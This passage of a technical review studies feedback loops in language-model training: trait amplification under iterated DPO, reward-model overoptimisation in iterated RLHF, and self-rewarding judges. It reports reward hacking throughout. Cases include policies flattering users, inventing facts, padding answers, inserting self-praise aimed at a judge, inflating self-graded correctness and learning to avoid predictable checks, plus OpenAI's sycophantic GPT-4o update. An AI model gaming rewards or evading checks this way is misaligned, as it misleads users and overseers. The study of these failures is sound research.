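where the fraction compares how likely the response is under the models that supplied the preferred and rejected examples. Let $\ell_t$ measure how much more the round-$t$ model favours a response with the trait over one without it, compared with the original model and in log-odds. Then

$$\ell_{t+1}^{\text{continual}}=\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)\ell_t,\qquad \ell_{t+1}^{\text{reset}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\ell_t .$$

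The experiments used $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.4, for which both versions would grow.

Real training stopped far short of that optimum, with one pass over 40 to 160 pairs in most runs. If a round can raise a trait by only about five points, a loop with resets stays about five points above the original, while a continual loop rises to 5, then 10, then 15 points above it, and so on. Roe and colleagues trained harder in some reset runs. With 600 pairs and a constant learning rate, the score for "lucky" rose slightly but levelled off after the second round, and much higher learning rates mostly made the models incoherent. Resets therefore worked across the range they tested, but they didn't test optimisation as heavy as that of a commercial training run.

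The experiment involved no users, so it shows only what can happen to a model if people always prefer the newer model's response, however extreme the trait has become. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that users might stop preferring it at some point, but cite work suggesting that people's preferences may drift toward what models already do. They name sycophancy as a natural candidate for growth, because users may consistently reward agreement, but it wasn't among the four traits they tested with DPO.

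### Biases that the model already has

Roe and colleagues mostly studied traits they had added. The clearest prediction of iterated learning is about biases a model has from the start, and two other papers from 2026 examine those.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten generations. Each generation restarted from the original model and trained on 50,000 generated passages. As the researchers expected, a bias toward simple patterns grew. The share of regular word forms in a set of English verbs rose in every generation they list, from 0.62 to 0.87, and German and Turkish showed the same trend.

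A second property, compositionality, didn't grow steadily. It is the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Guo and colleagues argue that learning from limited data first makes language more systematic, but that without pressure to communicate, the language then degenerates. When they kept only the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of how well they conveyed information, compositionality ended at 0.48. When they kept a random 70%, it ended at 0.33, so the improvement came from selecting for quality rather than from using less data.

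To check that the early rise wasn't just a clean-up of messy text, they also started from artificially regular passages. Compositionality rose again before falling to 0.33, but the rise was only from 0.52 to 0.54, which is weak evidence against the clean-up explanation. Guo and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues' account of steady amplification doesn't predict a rise followed by a fall. The result is still compatible with drift toward a prior, because a property of the language can overshoot on the way. Runs from the two starting points also ended close together, as that theory predicts.

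In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias in a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on professional biographies, then had it either continue the first 30 tokens of real biographies or write new ones after seeing three examples. For their main measure, they compared how accurately the model identified men's and women's occupations. They calculated the accuracy gap in percentage points for each of 28 professions, then combined the gaps into one typical gap (their root mean square).

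| Training data | Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | Continual | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Continued biographies | Reset | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Continued biographies | Continual | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| New biographies | Reset | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
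| New biographies | Continual | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

Synthetic text widened the gap in the first round under all four designs, while human text didn't. Later rounds were less consistent than the paper's description of progressive amplification suggests. With continued biographies and resets, nearly all the increase came in round 1. With new biographies and continual training, the gap returned almost to its starting level. By then the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen to chance, so the gap may have narrowed because the model was failing rather than becoming fairer. The measure is also noisy. In one of the designs with resets, the gap for nurses alone went from 8 points to 49 and back to 12 in three successive rounds.

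Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness declines before general ability does. In their main continual run, the fairness gap widened in round 1 while MMLU barely moved. But MMLU also fell from 42% to 35% in the runs on human text, which means that much of the later MMLU decline in the main run can't be due to synthetic data.

Resets offered much less protection here than in the DPO experiment. Iterated learning suggests this is because returning to the original model removes traits the original lacked but restores any bias it had.

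Keeping earlier data may help where resets don't. In an older experiment by Ze Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 grew more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on articles it had generated. *Can AI Retrain Itself Into a Bias Loop?*, a repost of that work, reports that preserving or accumulating earlier data reduced both the bias and model collapse. It also attributes the two to distinct sets of neurons, so collapse may not reveal a growing bias. Roe, Guo and Proskurina and their colleagues all replaced the synthetic data each round, so their studies don't show how much accumulating older text would have changed the results.

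## Does retraining the reward model each round prevent exploitation?

Traits grew in the DPO experiments because the training pairs always favoured the newest model. RLHF bases its rewards on people's choices instead, but during optimisation a reward model predicts those choices. It learned from comparisons between an earlier policy's responses. As training raises the score, the policy moves toward responses unlike any in those comparisons, where the reward model can only extrapolate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping.

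### The overoptimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before quality falls. Human comparisons were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the raters' place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which the researchers used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, with the 6-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

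$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where the starting policy scores zero and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty). The slope, $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, is zero at

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta\,d^*.$$

Beyond this peak the gold reward falls, returning to its starting level when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which put the peak further out. Adding a KL penalty worked like early stopping, because the policy followed the same curve but stopped sooner.

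Two kinds of error shape the curve. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, choosing high-scoring responses partly selects for noise that raised their scores. True quality therefore rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises under fairly general assumptions. Gao and colleagues attribute the later fall in true quality mainly to errors on responses outside the reward model's training data. New comparisons can reduce these errors, but they do little about the random noise.

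The curve comes from GPT-3-era models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested how general it is by fitting it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

Gold reward doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with a KL penalty, and the gold reward levelled off. But between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward, so exploitation can continue while quality stays flat.

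Training the reward model on more comparisons raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analysed a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the gain in gold reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

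where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Past a certain point, a larger $K$ is useless without more data. In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold reward grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. A plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse, so the firm finding is that returns diminish very quickly.

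The proof assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on any information about the rewards. Iterated RLHF violates this assumption because it collects new comparisons on the updated policy's outputs.

### Retraining on current outputs

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were early users of iterated RLHF, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons before each round of policy training. Their reward models had been unreliable for high-scoring responses, which they attributed to a lack of data on such responses. Multiple rounds are now normal, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as "rarely a single pass".

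Gao and colleagues calculated what their curve would imply for such a loop. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance $d/k$ with the same constants, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. They didn't test this and expected it to fail for large $k$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop for four rounds. Their policy was Pythia-410m, an open 410-million-parameter model, and their main reward models had 70 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the human labels for 1,000 instructions per round and also served as the gold reward. Each round then trained the policy for 6,000 steps with PPO, a policy-gradient method, using a very light KL penalty of 0.0001. They ran most settings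 with eight random seeds and one with four. They compared three design choices.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | Latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | Pooling was best, mainly at KL divergences of 50–200 nats |
| Reward to optimise | Latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all of them, or one model with their averaged weights | Little difference between them with small reward models |
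| Policy's starting point | Original model, previous round's model, or a blend | The original was most robust and the previous model worst |

In round 1, the gold reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed roughly 200 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By round 4, with policy resets, the gold reward stayed positive at high KL divergence under all three ways of choosing data.

Fresh data must account for part of this improvement, because a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions held up much better than the one in round 1 despite having no more data. Pooling also gives the reward model more data, four times as much by round 4. It may also help because a policy restarted from the original model initially responds as that model did, and only the older data covers those responses.

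### Can several reward models replace more data?

Training on a growing pool takes more compute each round, so Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing the old reward models. Earlier work on combining reward models had made this look promising. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They optimised the mean score, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The mean can still be too high if one model badly overrates a response, whereas the lowest score is too high only if all five overrate it.

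When the policy returned the best-scoring of many samples, both cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation. Under PPO, they also needed a KL penalty of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Ensembles helped less in the iterated loop. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither the mean nor weight averaging clearly beat the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum came close to the pooled-data result by round 4. One possible reason is that the ensemble's members differed in training data as well as seed. Each was trained on a different policy's outputs, so a low score might come from an outdated model that hadn't been trained on such responses. More generally, as Wang and colleagues note, reward models that share pretraining make correlated errors, and taking the minimum can't correct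 an error that every member makes.

### Why resetting the policy helps

The policy's starting point mattered even when the reward model was improving. In runs that continued from the previous round's policy, overoptimisation returned in round 2, and the mean gold reward never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, since after long optimisation the policy's outputs vary too little for a better reward model to select from. Runs that sampled their preference data in the same way but reset the policy improved every round.

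The blended option starts each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. Its average performance improved steadily, but runs that had badly overoptimised didn't recover, and it never quite matched a full reset. Larger reward models improved its results, and the researchers suspect that it might catch up after more rounds. A full reset, however, discards whatever the policy has learned, which limits how much the loop can improve it.

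Retraining the reward model and resetting the policy therefore solve different problems. A corrected reward model gives a bad behavior a lower score, but a policy that has almost stopped producing alternatives learns little from the correction unless a reset brings them back.

### Does the loop settle?

Gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth under every design. The gains were well short of the $k$-fold growth in Gao and colleagues' formula, but this isn't a fair test of it. In the formula, distance from the original model accumulates over the rounds, whereas the best design here returns to that model each time. Four rounds are also too few to tell whether the plateau is lasting or temporary.

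Wolf and colleagues describe a true end point as a "performatively stable" reward model, meaning that optimising a policy against it and then retraining on that policy's outputs gives the same reward model back. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to such a point under three conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model produces only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO generally violates this condition because a slight change in scores can make a very different response the best one, so the plateau has been observed but not proved.

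Average scores also gave too favourable a picture. To compare whole distributions, the researchers rescaled the proxy and gold rewards to mean zero and variance one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For proxy rewards $r,r'$ and gold rewards $s,s'$, all drawn independently, it is defined by

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(r,r')+\mathbb E\,k(s,s')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(r,s),$$

where $k$ is a similarity score that is highest when its two inputs are equal. The result is zero when the two distributions match. In every round the MMD first fell and then rose again at high KL divergence, most steeply in round 1. The average proxy and gold scores grew closer over the rounds, but this mismatch in the distributions persisted.

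The MMD can also miss errors in the proxy. Because the rewards are rescaled, it doesn't detect a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount. It also doesn't measure whether both models give high scores to the same responses. If the gold rewards of two answers are +1 and −1 and the proxy reverses them, the distributions are identical and the MMD is zero.

### When retraining reinforces the error

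Retraining could make exploitation worse, because the policy determines what the next reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, separate two effects of a policy update. The update changes the policy's score under the current reward model, and it changes the next reward model by altering its training data. Standard iterated RLHF ignores the second effect. Their analysis shows that the policy can then settle into poor responses that score well, and that retraining on those responses preserves the error.

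In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the standard loop first approached the best response and then drifted away. This was especially likely when the network was too small to represent the true reward. Such a network can't be accurate everywhere, so retraining it on one region can introduce errors in another. The simulation kept only the 50 most recent examples, which is much less past data than in the pooled approach that worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

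Gauthier and colleagues propose a correction based on how retraining changes each score. If the latest retraining lowered a response's score, the reward model had probably been overrating it, and the policy should avoid similar responses. They tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 short rounds, with another Llama model as the simulated rater. On 817 questions from a truthfulness test, a judge model preferred the corrected policy 242 times and the standard one 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated rater's preferences directly won 440 to 256, but it had information that a real system would lack. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not that the standard loop had collapsed, since neither compares that loop with its own starting point.

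A loop can also fail to settle when the reward is perfectly accurate. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied repeated preference training over a fixed list of responses, using a close relative of DPO. Let $c$ be how closely the reference policy follows the latest policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for the latest policy itself. Let $q$ be the share of compared responses that the latest policy supplies, and $s$ the strength of each update. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability $\tfrac12+m$. An even mix of the three responses is then unstable if

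$$c^2+\frac{m^2s^2q^2}{3}>1.$$

For example, with $m=0.3$, $s=4$ and $q=1$, a loop that starts near the even mix settles there if $c=0.5$ but keeps cycling if $c=0.8$. If the reference is always the latest policy, the loop cycles no matter how weak the updates are.

With consistent preferences, that same choice moves all the probability to the top-ranked response. Raters do prefer this response, so the loop loses variety but isn't exploiting the reward model. A fixed reference, weaker updates and more outside data make the loop more stable. Chen and colleagues checked these results in simulations built from human ratings, without training a language model. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of preferences they kept were circular, even though they compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which makes circular preferences more likely.

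Developers can also correct the reward during a round instead of waiting for the next one. Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward for a random fraction of training responses, and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated the response by more than a set margin. They kept the expected penalty constant and varied how often they checked. Checking 20% of responses instead of 2% raised the policy's win rate with independent judges by about 4 percentage points, while rare checks with large penalties barely helped. When they checked only the responses that one proxy scored much higher than another did, a small excess of responses appeared just below the threshold that triggered a check, an early sign that policies can learn to avoid predictable ones.

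### What fresh labels cannot fix

Simulated labels make these experiments affordable, but the labelling model's judgement is then correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that real RLHF has another source of overoptimisation, the difference between what raters choose and what they want. In one case, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

Some of these studies add random errors to the labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of them, because human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Aouad and colleagues found similar growth with about a third of the labels changed. Random errors mostly average out. For example, if raters choose the better answer 90% of the time and a quarter of their labels are then flipped, the better answer still wins 70% of comparisons.

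Errors that raters share don't average out when the reward model is retrained. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a better one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the flattering answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by $1.5^{10}\approx58$, so a policy that flattered 10% of the time now does so 86.5% of the time. Retraining on fresh comparisons produces the same 0.41 difference. If each round starts again from the original policy, flattery stays at 86.5%. If each round instead uses the previous policy as its reference, flattery reaches 99.7% in the second round. The reward model agrees with its raters perfectly throughout, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

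An unwanted trait can persist through retraining even if raters don't like it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a 7-billion-parameter model whose better answers also showed a bias. They found that iterated RLHF couldn't remove the bias without sacrificing quality, because a comparison records which answer raters preferred but not why.

Whether a trait grows depends on whether the reward favours it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward models gave roughly the same score whether or not an answer accepted a user's false suggestion, and training changed sycophancy little. One proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. A second proxy, with the same training data and almost the same accuracy, gave higher scores to answers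 that explained how to look up the information. Policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model. Replacing one reward model with another of equal accuracy may therefore change the form of exploitation without removing it.

In OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a production model, the reward began to favour agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. The new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

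The same update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But outdated feedback is an unlikely cause, since the ratings came from real ChatGPT users. The checks before release had a similar weakness to the reward. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, and the standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. It finished the rollout on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

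## Can a model improve by grading its own answers?

In a self-rewarding loop, the policy replaces the human raters of RLHF, so each round of training changes the judge as well as the answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known version in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They hoped that letting the judge improve with the policy would remove the limit imposed by a frozen reward model.

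### The original loop

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each answer three times out of 5, and the loop averages the grades. The rubric gives a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
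4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, continuing from its current weights.

The first of the paper's three iterations is the initial fine-tuning, so the model graded itself in only two rounds. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as human raters.

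| Model | Win rate | Judging accuracy | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial fine-tuning | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-graded round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred the later models. The models barely improved at mathematics and logical reasoning. The loop wasn't fully closed, because another company's model, Claude 2, helped decide when to stop training in each round.

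### Two kinds of feedback

Better judging can improve the next round's data. Suppose the judge orders a fraction $a$ of pairs correctly and makes its mistakes at random. Correct and reversed pairs then partly cancel, leaving a useful signal proportional to $2a-1$. The rise in accuracy from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds would strengthen that signal by about 10%, from 0.57 to 0.63. The human-ranked grading examples had already raised accuracy much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%.

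Biases don't cancel in this way. Suppose a model writes four answers to each prompt, with an average length of 1,000 characters and a standard deviation of 300. Length has nothing to do with quality, but the judge adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. If both quality and length follow normal distributions, the best-scoring of four answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean score. When true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the chosen answer's average advantages over a typical answer are

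$$\text{quality: }\frac{1.03\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.25}},\qquad \text{length: }\frac{1.03\times0.5}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+0.25}}\times 300\text{ characters}.$$

| Spread of true quality, $\sigma$ | Quality gain with a fair judge | Quality gain with the biased judge | Average length of chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1,138 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 1,218 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 1,276 |

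At first the bias toward length reduces the quality gain by only about a tenth, so the model gets both better and wordier. If training makes the answers more similar in quality, length determines which answer is preferred in more of the pairs. The chosen answers are longer than average and the rejected ones are shorter by the same amount, so DPO learns from a length difference twice that size.

A judge that overrates every answer equally wouldn't cause this problem, because the ranking would stay the same. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly points out that a constant bias can't make the proxy score rise while the gold score falls. The harmful biases are those that depend on something the policy can change.

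Judges can also prefer shorter answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a judge of conversational style chose the shorter answer in 68% of pairs, and the median answer in one DPO run shrank to 75 characters. Matching the lengths within each pair didn't fix this, because casual wording tends to be brief. Adding a training term that kept the probability of the chosen answers high restored some of the length.

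*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a clearer case of exploitation. A 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Training raised the share it marked correct from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%. Five rounds gave much the same result. When training instead rewarded exact matches with the known answers, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's pass rate didn't inflate.

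The size of the effect depended on how many wrong answers the judge accepted. This model initially passed 65% of its own wrong answers, while a Llama model that passed only 13% showed a smaller effect. The gap between pass rate and accuracy was also smaller, at 9 to 13 points, when the model wrote out its reasoning and got most problems right.

A model's judgement of its own work can improve during training if the reward depends mainly on something else. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent learned mainly from whether it completed its tasks, with a small extra reward based on its own criticism of its steps. Over 50 training steps, the accuracy of that criticism rose from 73% to 90%, measured against GPT-5.5's judgements. This result does not show that a model can do without outside checks.

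### Training the model to judge

The original loop trains the model to write better answers, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained both skills. Their model wrote answers, graded them, and then compared pairs of its own judgements as a "meta-judge". They used its preferences among both answers and judgements as DPO data.

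They also controlled length directly by choosing the shortest answer in a top band of scores, rather than always the highest-scoring one, and rejecting the longest answer in a bottom band. For example, if scores run from 3 to 5 and each band covers 40% of that range, the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least 4.2.

Starting from Llama 3 8B, they ran four rounds. A version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length gave these win rates:

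| Loop | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The original Llama model, before fine-tuning on grading examples, scored 22.9%. Answers stayed close to 2,000 characters in both loops, so length can't explain these gains. This makes the improvement in the original loop more credible too, although GPT-4 was again the judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and the simpler loop at 27.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

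The meta-judge deteriorated quickly. Between its first and second rounds, it went from choosing the judgement that gave the higher score 63% of the time to 98%. It also chose the judgement listed first 68% of the time, up from 44%, even though the method included a correction for position. The judge learned to grade more generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Wu and colleagues stopped training the judge after two rounds and trained the model only on answering in the last two.

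Judge training may not have produced a lastingly better judge. When each model picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the final Meta-Rewarding model's choices and 64.4% of the simpler loop's. On pairs that GPT-4 had labelled first, agreement was 57% and 53%, not far above chance. Agreement with human rankings improved at first but not in later rounds.

### Attempts to stop the decline

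Researchers have since tried to make the grades more reliable or the preference pairs more informative. The table compares three of these later methods with plain self-rewarding. It shows the starting and final scores, plus the best score if it came before the end. The scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Self-graded rounds | Plain self-rewarding | Modified loop |
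|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM, Llama 3 | 5 | 80.2 → 81.0 → 68.6 | 80.2 → 83.7 → 82.7 |
| Temporal Self-Rewarding, Llama 3.1 8B | 2 (plain loop: 4) | 8.7 → 19.9 | 8.7 → 27.9 |
| Process-based Self-Rewarding, 7B | 3 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 51.3 → 55.7 |
| Process-based Self-Rewarding, 72B | 3 | 57.1 → 58.7 → 55.8 | 55.9 → 60.6 |

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) ran the longest of these loops. Because small models grade poorly with a rubric, it instead rewarded answers by how much more likely they had become since the start of training, which favours whatever training has already strengthened. Average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests peaked after one round of the plain loop and had fallen by more than 12 points by the fifth. Nearly all of that decline came after the second round, where the original study stopped.

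CREAM ranks each set of answers with both the current model and the previous round's model. It converts their agreement into a number $C$ between 0 and 1, then trains with weight $C$ on the current model's preferences and $1-C$ on those preferences reversed. Unstable judgements therefore have less influence. But this method can't detect a bias that both models share, and an ensemble of reward models has the same limitation.

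In CREAM's first round, the average $C$ was only 0.39, so the formula put more weight on the reversed preferences than on the model's own. Accuracy still rose, so filtering out noise may not fully explain why CREAM works. The starting model also matters. With the weaker Llama 2, CREAM raised accuracy from 49.4% to only 50.5% in two rounds, while an external reward model with access to task labels raised it to 59.4%.

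*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the shrinking quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. In the plain loop, this gap shrank ninefold over four rounds, according to GPT-4o-mini's scores. As the answers become more alike, their contributions to the DPO update cancel, and the loop stalls even if the judge is unbiased. The proposed method takes rejected answers from the original model when those score worse, and trains a temporary "future" model to supply better chosen answers.

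The old rejected answers account for most of the gain. Without the future model, four rounds gave an unadjusted win rate of 29.1%, compared with 29.4% for two rounds of the full method. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the full method beat plain self-rewarding by less than one point. The full method also closely resembles the DPO design in which Roe and colleagues found that traits grew. Both contrast new answers with the original model's and continue from the latest weights, so the contrast that keeps the model learning could also amplify a shared bias, which these benchmarks might not detect.

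*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had the model compare possible next steps in solving a maths problem rather than grade the finished answer. The final averages look good, but two of the six tests are small competition sets, and one extra correct answer on the 30-problem AIME moves the average by about half a point. On the larger MATH test, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 73.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 75.6% to 76.6% for the larger one. The models' initial training also used judgements from OpenAI's o1, filtered for agreement with a separate reward model, so they didn't learn to judge on their own.

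*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, but it defines the reward as the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. Maximising that reward is a form of sharpening, so the guarantees don't show that a model can safely grade itself with a rubric.

### Training the judge on labels it didn't choose

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a judge in every round without using its own grades as labels. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks and another, the Solver, answers them. The judge then learns from two kinds of preference pair:

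- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should beat the Solver's direct answer.

To check these assumptions, Chu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better, leaving out ties.

| Round | Solver's answer beats the Challenger's | Assembled answer beats the direct one |
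|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 21.1% |
| 2–3 | Above 60% | Below 50% |
| 4 onward | Falls to about 66% | Above 50%, later about 70–80% |

If the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of the first round's labels were right. That makes the signal $2a-1$ about 0.09, so the judge could not have learned much that was useful from that round. By the later rounds, roughly 70% of the labels were right.

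When the judge was trained along with 4-billion-parameter policies, average scores rose through all ten rounds, from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, scores rose at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing at 52.7 and 16.4. Loops with a frozen judge thus achieved 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so training the judge mattered more where answers were hard to check.

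Chu and colleagues describe J-Zero as needing no external data, but its judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, twice the size of the policies, so strictly speaking J-Zero isn't a model grading itself. The labels could also teach the judge a new bias toward length, because the assembled answers are meant to be more comprehensive and so may be longer. However, the trained judge did improve on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models.

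*EvoLM* (2026) instead keeps the judge fixed and trains a second model to write the grading criteria, which people can at least read and check.

### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can exploit even a separate judge by adding claims to its answers that they are good. The Qwen Team at Alibaba found this while training *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions, such as what a terminal will display after a command. A language model judged the predictions on five criteria. The policy began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Its scores rose without the predictions becoming more accurate.

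The team made three changes:

- Programs checked some of the predictions, and these checks made up 10% of the combined reward.
- Where only one output could be correct, the judge had to require an exact match, so added praise earned nothing.
- Software passed only the marked prediction to the judge, which kept any self-praise in the policy's reasoning out of view.

The team says these measures mitigated the problem, but doesn't report how much each one contributed.

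*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case in a loop that rewrites prompts instead of updating weights. The judge gave higher scores to explanations with certain keywords, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with a block of them. The researchers had tuned the judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 52% of the time.

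## Why does rewarding agreement help at first and then fail?

Length and self-praise can raise a judge's grade, but they don't directly affect a majority vote, which compares only final answers. The majority-vote reward relies on a model's most common answer being right more often than a single sample is. In these loops, a round is one weight update, usually called a step.

### A rise, then a fall

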